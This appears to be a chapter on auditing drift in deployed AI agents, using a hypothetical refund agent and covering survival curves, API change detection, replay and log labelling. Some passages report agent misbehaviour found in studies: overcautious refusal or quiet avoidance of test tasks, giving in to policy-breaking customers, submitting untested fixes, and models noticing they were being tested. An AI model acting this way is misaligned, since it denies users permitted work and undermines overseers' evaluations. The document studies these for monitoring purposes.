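Backlund and Petersson found that average tool use in Vending-Bench fell as the simulated days passed. They attribute most of the fall for the two best models to runs that had already ended. The average alone therefore can't show whether every agent was slowing down or some had stopped while the rest carried on as before.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, separates these possibilities. A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet had a first departure, such as a first decision without an identity check. Suppose ten shops use the same refund agent for six months:

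| Month | Shops without a departure at the start | First departures | Shops that then stop using the agent | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Each month, the auditor multiplies the previous survival figure by the share of remaining shops that get through the month:

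survival in month 3 = 0.80 × (1 − 1/7) = 0.69

This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier method. It includes the three shops that stopped early only up to the point when they stopped. The average time to a departure, 2.6 months, covers only the five of the ten shops that had one.

The shape of the curve also helps predict results over a longer deployment. Suppose two agents each complete 20 steps without a departure in half their runs. The first agent's departures all happen at step 1, while the second agent has a 3.4% chance of a departure at every step. If these patterns continue to step 100, half of the first agent's runs will still be free of departures, but only 3% of the second's will be. A one-step test would have made the second agent look much safer.

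In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, with models from eight families. At each step, an agent could either wait for a reward or claim it immediately and end the run. The researchers varied whether other agents could see the choice, how much the agent deliberated, and whether its assigned character was under stress. They plotted survival curves and estimated how each condition changed the chance that an agent still waiting at a given step would claim the reward.

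The researchers also sorted 13,780 written explanations from agents that claimed the reward. Agents that claimed it early more often gave impulsive reasons, while those that claimed it later more often mentioned fatigue or weighed drawbacks against benefits. So a fix that prevents early failures may do little to prevent late ones. Among agents that claimed the reward, those that deliberated longer were more likely to contradict themselves.

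A twenty-step waiting game is very different from six months of refund claims. Each run of the game also ended at the first claim, whereas a deployed agent carries on and may return to its old behaviour, as Claudius did on 1 April. A survival curve shows when departures begin, but the auditor still needs a control chart to find out whether they last.

### Agents in changing surroundings

An agent can also go wrong by failing to adapt. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days and the agent keeps applying a note with the old limit, its errors will accumulate even though its decisions are consistent.

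Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models on this problem. They built 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema booking system and a medical appointments desk, and gave each agent a series of 16 to 32 related tasks in each. Agents could save what they learned about where things were and which rules applied. At 26 points, the researchers changed something without announcing it.

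The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 81 out of 100 with its saved notes and 26 when the researchers cleared them between tasks. On the first task after a change, it scored only 50 with notes.

Agents used their tools more when their surroundings changed. Across all the models, they averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task over the three tasks before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected and 11.21 by the fourth. An auditor who charts tool use might therefore notice a change that nobody reported.

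An agent may still be adapting after its tool use has returned close to normal. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before a change. After the first affected task, the notes contained 21% of the new information they needed. After the fourth, they contained 65%, although tool use was by then only half a round above its earlier level. Some of the missing information may not have come up in those four tasks, so the agents were not necessarily careless. They were better at keeping information that was still valid, with 88–91% of it correct throughout.

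More activity also did not always lead to better notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used more rounds on the first affected task but tried to update its notes slightly less often than before. After every policy change, the shop's auditor could compare the agent's saved notes with the current refund policy instead of waiting for wrong decisions to build up.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* proposes a single score for an agent's stability over time. Its Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures in four groups of three, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

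index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural limits

The last group covers the length of answers, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Each index value covers a window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

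The paper's best-known result, that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, also comes from its simulation. The simulation covered 847 workflows and modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and its assumptions determine how quickly the models decline. The result therefore doesn't show that the refund agent, with 100 claims a day, would drift before the end of its first day. Readers can easily miss that the figure is simulated, because the paper's limitations section describes data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months.

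The definition of drift also varies within the paper. The median of 73 refers to an index below 0.85, the alarm uses 0.75, and the performance comparison uses 0.70. A 50-interaction window that starts after the baseline is not complete until interaction 70, yet a quarter of the simulated workflows had supposedly drifted by interaction 52. For those workflows, the calculation must have used incomplete windows or included part of the baseline.

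Even with real data, the index could miss serious changes. If the human-intervention measure fell to zero and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. If all three measures of tool use fell to zero, it would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. The index could also fall when the agent treats every kind of claim as before, because a change in the mix of cases, such as claims from a batch of faulty kettles, would alter which tools it uses.

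Several of the individual measures are still useful, including the order of tool calls and the rate of human intervention. The shop's auditor could put each one on its own control chart.

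## Repeating fixed questions to a deployed system

In a long trial, the agent's own decisions affect the cases it receives later. An auditor can avoid this by giving a live system the same inputs at set intervals, such as the same 200 refund claims on the first of every month. If the system's decisions differ between March and June, the cause can't be a change in the claims, such as an influx from a batch of faulty kettles. The difference must come from chance, a change in the system, or a change in the information its tools look up.

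### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June.

But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also tested composite numbers, and found that the March version called almost every number prime while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but there was little evidence of a change in its ability to tell primes from composites.

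The critics also objected that the coding test partly measured formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for a revised paper, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had probably got better at coding, but a company that ran GPT-4's output unedited would still have had to fix its own software.

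The revised paper also compares one change with chance variation. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so the researchers already knew that the model had changed. Detecting unannounced changes takes frequent checks, which are expensive to run with benchmarks. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

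### Tracking token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. A small change to the model can alter these probabilities without altering the answer, so the probabilities are a more sensitive sign of change than the answer's text.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Identical requests return slightly different numbers, so the researchers compare averages over many requests:

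S = average over all tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| C | −3.0 | −3.6 | 0.6 |

S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. Token C's probability has fallen from about 5.0% to 2.7%, although A is still the most likely reply.

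In laboratory tests, the researchers pooled the responses from before and after a change, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and counted how often a random split gave an S at least as large as the actual before-and-after split did. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example conversation, which changed the model's parameters slightly.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model. Each hour, they calculated S between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the invented example would not be reported. They needed a strict rule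 because the hourly checks came to about 375,000 comparisons, and a test at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms.

The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. OpenAI's result covers only 6.9 endpoint-years, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4 a year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

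None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a particular change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Each comparison covers only two days, so the rule can also miss a gradual replacement, as can any rule that uses a moving baseline.

Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

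### Using only the model's replies

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect model changes without the probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a small change to a model usually has no visible effect on its replies, except on inputs where two tokens are nearly tied for most likely. On these inputs, an unchanged model may return either token, but even a small change can make it return the same one every time.

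To find such inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep any that produce more than one reply. If two tokens are exactly tied, three tries have a 1 − 2 × (1/2)³ = 75% chance of producing both. For most endpoints, the search takes fewer than 1,500 requests.

They choose five of these inputs and send each one 50 times to record the usual mix of replies. At each later check they send each input three times and measure how far the mix has moved:

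distance = ½ × sum over all replies of |old share − new share|

Suppose an input used to produce "the" and "a" equally often. If all three new replies are "the", the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If two are "the" and one is "a", it is about 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so this result on one input is weak evidence of a change. But the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical replies on all five inputs in the same check is about 0.1%.

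The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief disturbances, but it also excludes any change in the first or last few days.

Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers who left the old name in their settings began using a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar replacement.

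Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, plus less than half a cent to set up. In a later search, the researchers found suitable inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method doesn't work when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

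### What a changed fingerprint means

Researchers call a record of this kind a fingerprint. A changed fingerprint is evidence that something about the served model has changed, but the refund decisions may still be the same. One of the 37 changes in the first study was probably only a change in how the provider converted tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 requests for each fingerprint, and accumulates the evidence with e-values. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Other legitimate changes can also trigger a flag. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists a provider's default system prompt and its penalties for repeated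 words among the choices that shift a model's replies.

A fingerprint can also be slow to show a change that does matter. In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model version at the next hourly fingerprint, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A temperature change could affect the refund agent's consistency more than new hardware would. The near-tie method uses a temperature of zero, which may differ from the shop's setting. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many providers' models behave differently at exactly zero than just above it, and the researchers can't explain why.

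An unchanged fingerprint doesn't prove that the provider is serving the right model, because the baseline may have been wrong from the start. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference version.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes a probe closer to an agent's work. It offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one the model picks. The provider's system prompt should affect these choices less than it affects the wording of a reply. That helps identify the model, but the probe could miss a change to the system prompt.

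A probe sent straight to the model also bypasses the shop's harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 did not affect the company's direct interface to the model, so such a probe would have missed them.

Fingerprints are still worth these prices because they show when a vendor changed the system. The auditor can then test that change as a possible cause by replaying old claims.

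### Replaying archived claims

A replay can test the whole agent, including its harness. The shop's order database has changed since the original decisions, so the auditor supplies the tool results from the decision log. When the agent looks up an order, it receives the record it saw when it first decided the claim. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this "mock replay" and propose using it to compare models or prompts on real past cases. They contrast it with live replay, where the agent queries current systems and may decide differently because the world has changed.

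Suppose the auditor replays 200 claims from the first 60 days, of which 50 are borderline, and 14 decisions differ from the originals. Repeated runs during the baseline period showed that two runs of the unchanged agent disagree on 10% of borderline claims and on one in 150 of the others. Therefore:

changes expected from noise = 50 × 0.10 + 150 × 1/150 = 6

If noise causes six changes on average, it would cause 14 or more only about 0.3% of the time. This assumes the average is known exactly. If the six came from a single earlier rerun of the same 200 claims, noise alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, so the auditor should estimate the noise from many reruns.

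The direction of the changes provides more evidence:

| Original decision | Approved on replay | Refused on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 36 | 2 |
| Refused | 12 | 150 |

If the agent hasn't changed, approvals should become refusals about as often as refusals become approvals. Here 12 of the 14 changes are towards approval, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of only about 1.3%. This calculation, McNemar's test, doesn't require an estimate of the noise, but it does require the auditor to choose claims without regard to the original decisions. In a set of 200 refusals, every change would be towards approval, even if the agent had not drifted.

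Overall, the agent approves ten more claims than before. If all the changes are on borderline claims, the approval rate for those claims has risen from 30% (15 of 50) to 50% (25 of 50). If the 14 changes had split evenly between new approvals and new denials, the approval rate would not have changed, but the number of changes would still be suspiciously high. The agent might have become less consistent, or stricter on some claims and more lenient on others.

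A single replay of each claim is less useful if the agent is inconsistent. If every borderline claim had a 30% chance of approval on each run, noise alone would change about 21 of the 50 decisions. The auditor would then have to run each claim many times and compare approval rates.

### What frozen results leave out

If the agent takes a new step during a replay, the log has no stored result for it. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. The recorded decision was the same in all three runs for 84% of the problems, but the sequence of tools was the same for only 26%.

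Suppose the refund agent now checks a customer's past claims, which it did not do before. The auditor needs a rule for such cases before the replay starts. It is better to report them separately, and rerun them on a saved copy of the old database if one exists, than to exclude them, because the extra check may be part of the drift. The same problem arises in conversations when the agent asks for a photograph but the original run asked for a receipt, because the customer's stored reply no longer fits.

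The software that reads the agent's answers can also distort the comparison. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a valid decision in an answer, it recorded a default one, so some of the agreement may be artificial. The shop should record unreadable answers as a separate outcome.

Frozen results also hide changes in the tools. If an update to the order-lookup tool removes delivery dates, the replay still supplies the old record with the date. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which steps run live and which come from the record. In one of its six test incidents, the refund tool took the refund amount from the order number. With every step frozen, the replay returned the same bad refund even after Chawla and Koul had fixed the tool. Running the refund tool live showed that the fix worked. The shop would need a test copy of its payment system to do this, or the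 replay could refund customers twice.

The date and the agent's memory can also affect its decisions. If the agent can see the current date, a jumper returned on day 20 may seem to have come back months late when the auditor replays the claim on day 150. Replaying the claims once with the baseline memory and once with the current memory would show how much the agent's saved notes affect its decisions. The auditor should first check whether those notes mention any of the test claims.

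A fixed set of claims gradually becomes less representative. Claims from January don't include products that the shop started selling in May, so the agent's decisions on those products could drift without changing the replay results. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, some of the old decisions will no longer be a suitable baseline.

The auditor can replace some of the claims every few months while keeping others for long-term comparison. If the original agent is still available, the auditor should run the new claims through it to get baseline decisions. Otherwise, the new claims can reveal only changes that happen after the auditor adds them.

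## Analysing the logs of deployed agents

A replay covers a few hundred chosen claims, while the refund shop's decision log covers all 18,000 from a 180-day deployment. The log also contains the steps behind each decision, so it can help the auditor explain a change as well as detect it. But the auditor can't go back and record anything the harness left out.

### What to record

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution covers its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and outputs are the final answer and any grade. An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

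| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Episode | Claim 6,412, day 65, 14:02:11 to 14:02:49 |
| Inputs | System prompt 14; customer's message ("it was a birthday present") and photograph |
| Tool calls and results | Order lookup: jumper, $50, delivered 12 days ago. Policy lookup: full text of version 3. Payment: $50 sent |
| Decision | Approved, $50 |
| Stated reason | Pulled thread may be a manufacturing fault |
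| Version and settings | Exact model version, harness build 212, temperature 0.7, medium reasoning |
| Memory | Copy 88 of the saved notes, with a new note from day 60: "be generous with customers who explain their situation" |
| Approval | Automatic rule for refunds up to $100; no person involved |
| Later outcome | Blank until a complaint or appeal arrives |

The harness should save tool results in full, because an agent may react to details that nobody expected. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, mention a safety test whose error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this showed the models they were being tested.

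The episode number also matters because the shop can't count on its vendor to piece together a claim afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) explains that the company can't reliably link its business customers' separate requests into sessions, so it had to analyse their agents' tool calls one at a time.

Memory needs a dated copy or a complete history of changes. The *Springdrift* agent's software never overwrites a stored record, so its operator can rebuild the memory as it stood at any moment. Even then, the text of a note is not enough, because the software gives older facts less weight:

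confidence after t days = starting confidence × 2^(−t/30)

A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 on day 1 has a confidence of 0.4 on day 31 and 0.2 on day 61. An agent with this kind of memory could change its decisions even if no one edits any text.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A refund agent would probably fall outside this class. Both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the one that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. The supplier must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, according to a written plan, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

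Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check the current legal text for its applicable date.

Six months is a short time to keep logs for an audit of drift. If the shop deleted each entry after 180 days, an auditor who arrived on day 241 would find no entries from the 60-day baseline. The shop should keep the baseline entries for as long as the agent is in use, if privacy law allows. If it has to delete the text, it can still keep anonymous daily counts of approvals and refusals for each kind of claim.

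### From a question to a set of labels

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a way of labelling the logs, validate the labels, and use the results. Their guide is mostly about benchmark logs, though it also covers chatbot conversations. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis for benchmarks only. The shop lacks a benchmark's fixed tasks and the answer key that usually comes with them, so its auditor also has to think about sampling and changes in the mix of claims.

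In the guide's main example, agents had scored unexpectedly badly on 40 hacking exercises, and the researchers wanted to know whether the test had worked properly. When they read some of the failed runs, they found agents that declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models, especially those from different generations, phrased them differently. The same problem could mislead an audit of drift, since a keyword count might fall after a model update only because the agent now refuses in other words.

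The researchers then defined four labels for an agent's behaviour: it did not refuse, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused throughout. They labelled whole runs because an agent that refuses at step 2 may comply at step 10. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also concludes that monitors must judge whole runs, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to an unacceptable result.

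The shop's auditor wants to know why approvals of borderline claims rose on day 61. A good start is to read 50 of these claims from before that day and 50 from after it, in random order and with the dates hidden. If the auditor notices that many approvals follow a personal appeal, such as the birthday present in claim 6,412, the next question is whether the agent responds to such appeals differently than it did before day 61.

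Kirgis and colleagues used a related label on the airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, for cases where a simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade and the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. This label would miss the change on day 61 because the shop's policy permits either decision on a pulled thread. The shop needs a label for the appeal itself, whether or not the agent breaks a rule.

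The auditor should use only the customer's first message to label whether the customer pleads, because later messages depend on what the agent does. If the agent started approving claims immediately, customers would have no reason to plead, and pleas would seem to have become rarer.

**Sampling.** Dubois and colleagues advise reading extra examples of rare but important cases. The auditor then has to weight the results. Suppose a month has 900 borderline claims and 2,100 others, and the auditor reads 200 borderline claims and 100 others. The agent skipped the identity check in 12 of the borderline claims (6%) and one of the others (1%). That is 13 out of 300, or 4.3%, but the estimate for the whole month is

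0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 1% = 2.5%

Without the weights, the figure could change from month to month just because the auditor read a different selection.

### A general list of agent actions

An auditor can also start from an existing set of labels. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Act-ONOMY, created from 565 descriptions of agents' behaviour in 20 research papers. Its ten main actions are grounding (exchanging information with people, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These are divided into 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories. For the refund agent, asking for a photograph is grounding, looking up the policy is retrieval, sending the payment is executing, and saving a note is memory.

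Gao and colleagues had a language model apply these labels to 100 runs from each of three agents. Of the two agents that repair software, one had 29.5% of its labelled actions marked "executing" and the other 17.3%, though the two samples contained different problems, which may explain part of the gap. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers looked for cases where an agent wrote that it could not test a repair but submitted it anyway. This happened in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

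The researchers suggest using the list to detect drift, but they didn't test it for that purpose. The list alone would not reveal the shop's change, because approving and refusing a claim both count as deciding. Percentages of actions can also mislead. If the agent makes two policy checks among ten actions for each claim, checks are 20% of its actions. If it then saves five extra notes per claim, checks fall to 13%, although it still makes two. The auditor should chart the number of checks per claim.

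### Labels from a language model

At three minutes a claim, a person would need 900 hours to label the shop's 18,000 claims, so the auditor will probably use a language model for most of them. Dubois and colleagues found that a labelling model sometimes started doing the task in the log instead of grading it, so the instructions should state the labelling model's job clearly. They also recommend making the model cite the passage that supports its label, since models sometimes report things that aren't in the log.

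People then label a sample without seeing the model's answers. In the refusal example, a model and a researcher chose the same label, out of four, in 99.0% of 400 logs. The guide names GPT-5 as the labelling model but gives this result for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was tested. While reviewing the results, the researchers found agents that had abandoned a task by declaring it impossible, and widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them. After a change like this, the auditor should validate the labels on a new sample, because the old one influenced the new definition.

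Models do worse when a label requires more judgement. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty airline tasks, such as those whose answer key contradicted the airline's policy, and judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. A team at Amazon had checked the same tasks separately.

| Labeller | Tasks marked faulty | Agreement with Kirgis and colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 82% | 0.64 |
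| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 72% | 0.44 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Because Kirgis and colleagues marked exactly half the tasks, anyone labelling at random would agree with them on about half. For GPT-5, therefore:

kappa = (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.72 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.44

Claude's agreement with the human teams was close to the two teams' agreement with each other. But Kirgis and colleagues had the models' labels before they checked the tasks, and the labels may have influenced their judgement. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also marked 12 sound tasks as faulty, so a person would need to check its labels before removing any tasks. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

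For Act-ONOMY's main actions, kappa was 0.87 between two people and 0.74 between a model and a person. This test used only 20 sentences from research papers, which are easier to read than raw logs.

The auditor can check some labels against facts that software records automatically. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. More than 90% of the sessions that a model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The shop could likewise check the label "refund approved" against its payment records.

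### Correcting for errors and freezing the model

If the auditor knows how often the labelling model is wrong, they can correct its totals. Suppose it recognises 90% of personal appeals but also finds an appeal in 10% of claims that have none. The correction is

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the model finds appeals in 26% of January's claims, the true share is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 20%. If it finds them in 34% of June's claims, the true share has risen to 30%.

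Now suppose customers don't change, but in May the auditor switches to a newer labelling model. It also recognises 90% of appeals but has a false-positive rate of 20%. In June it will flag appeals in 0.90 × 20% + 0.20 × 80% = 34% of claims. The uncorrected figures rise from 26% to 34%, just as they would if appeals had become more common.

The auditor should use one labelling model, with fixed instructions and settings, for the whole comparison. A model with downloadable weights is easier to keep unchanged than one that a vendor may retire. If the auditor has to replace the model, Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole labelling setup again. The auditor should also relabel the old logs, so that the same model has labelled both periods.

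The model's error rates can change even if the model is frozen. Language models tend to miss details in the middle of long texts, so the model may overlook more if the agent's logs grow longer. Language models also sometimes favour text from similar models, which could affect how the model rates the quality of the agent's replies after the shop changes vendor. People should therefore check a sample from each period and calculate a separate error rate for each.

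Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a useful labeller, because finding one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They are replying to critics who object that a model used to check another would itself need checking. Their argument seems right for personal appeals, but the results on faulty airline tasks show why people still need to check the labels.

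### Comparing two periods

The comparison should start within each kind of case, because the mix of cases can change quickly. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A change in the overall success rate over those months could therefore come from a change in the kind of work rather than in the agent.

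In the shop, suppose half of all borderline claims contain a personal appeal, in both periods:

| Borderline claims | Approved, days 31–60 | Approved, days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|
| With an appeal | 135 of 450 (30%) | 315 of 450 (70%) |
| Without an appeal | 135 of 450 (30%) | 135 of 450 (30%) |
| All | 270 of 900 (30%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |

The whole increase comes from claims with an appeal. Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating a risk ratio, which here is the approval rate with an appeal divided by the rate without one. This ratio rises from 1.0 to 70/30 = 2.3.

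Labelling errors would make the difference look smaller. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the group labelled as appeals from days 61–90 would contain 405 real appeals and 45 other claims. The approval rate would be 66% in that group and 34% in the other group, so the risk ratio would be only 1.9. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the agent's decisions. Hiding those decisions from the labelling model makes that assumption safer.

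The auditor thought of this label after reading some of the claims, so they should test it on claims they haven't read. If they test several labels, each one needs a stricter threshold, as it does when they track several measures. The table also doesn't prove that the appeals cause the approvals, since customers who explain themselves may have stronger cases. The auditor could check this by replaying some claims with the appeal deleted. The control charts described earlier can then show when the agent's response to appeals changed.

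Customers can analyse logs too, and the dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 included an analysis of 6,852 logged sessions.

### Springdrift's 23 days

*Springdrift* shows how much detail a log can hold. During a 23-day trial, the agent was active on 19 days and served one operator. The log grew to 24,035 entries and covered 3,797 tool calls, but all the stored records took up only 41.3 megabytes.

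The developer, Seamus Brady, reconstructs one decision from the log. At 11:05 on 28 March, a request passed the safety checks and went to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next 56 seconds the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, then replied. Brady says this is when the agent diagnosed a fault in its own records, but elsewhere he dates that diagnosis to 15 March.

The trial offers little evidence about drift. Brady chose five episodes to illustrate what the agent could do, not to form a representative sample. The agent had no stable baseline because he used seven models during the trial and kept adjusting the safety checks, which blocked 37% of the items they examined or sent them back for changes. He also built a drift detector but has not evaluated it.

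One of the episodes shows why the harness should record which program or person sent each message, whatever the conversation appears to show. The main agent could hand work to helper agents, which had a tool for asking the human operator questions. On 21 March the main agent worked out that the tool was feeding the helpers' text into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool. Until then, an auditor could have mistaken a helper's message for a human instruction.

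### Human approval as a measure

It is risky for auditors to treat a rise in approvals as a sign that an agent has improved, because approvals also vary with users' experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's February study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

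Anthropic explains the rise as people learning to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But it notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would by default use an automatic check instead of asking the user to approve each action. A chart of human approvals would show a sharp break around that date, even if neither the model nor the users' opinion of it had changed.

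An approval doesn't show that someone looked carefully at the request. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results in support of its new default. Still, the decline within sessions is a reason for auditors to be cautious about relying on approvals.

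Suppose the refund agent sends 100 wrong refunds a month to a human reviewer, who catches 17 in the first month. If the reviewer's attention fades as the testers' did, the reviewer might later catch only five. Rejections would drop by about 70%, and the agent would seem to have improved although it was making just as many mistakes. The shop can measure the reviewer's attention by planting known bad refunds among the requests and blocking payment on any that are approved. The log should also distinguish approval by a person from approval by a rule.

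### Missing outcomes and private data

Logs often end before anyone knows whether a decision was right. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic could not see whether people went on to use the code. For its strictest measure of success, it required firm evidence in the session, such as passing tests or a user's explicit confirmation. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

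The refund shop has a similar problem with complaints. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it wrongly grants one, so a more lenient agent will get fewer complaints even if its decisions get worse. Recent customers have also had less time to complain. The auditor should count complaints within a fixed time, such as 30 days after each decision, and have a person review a random sample of approvals.

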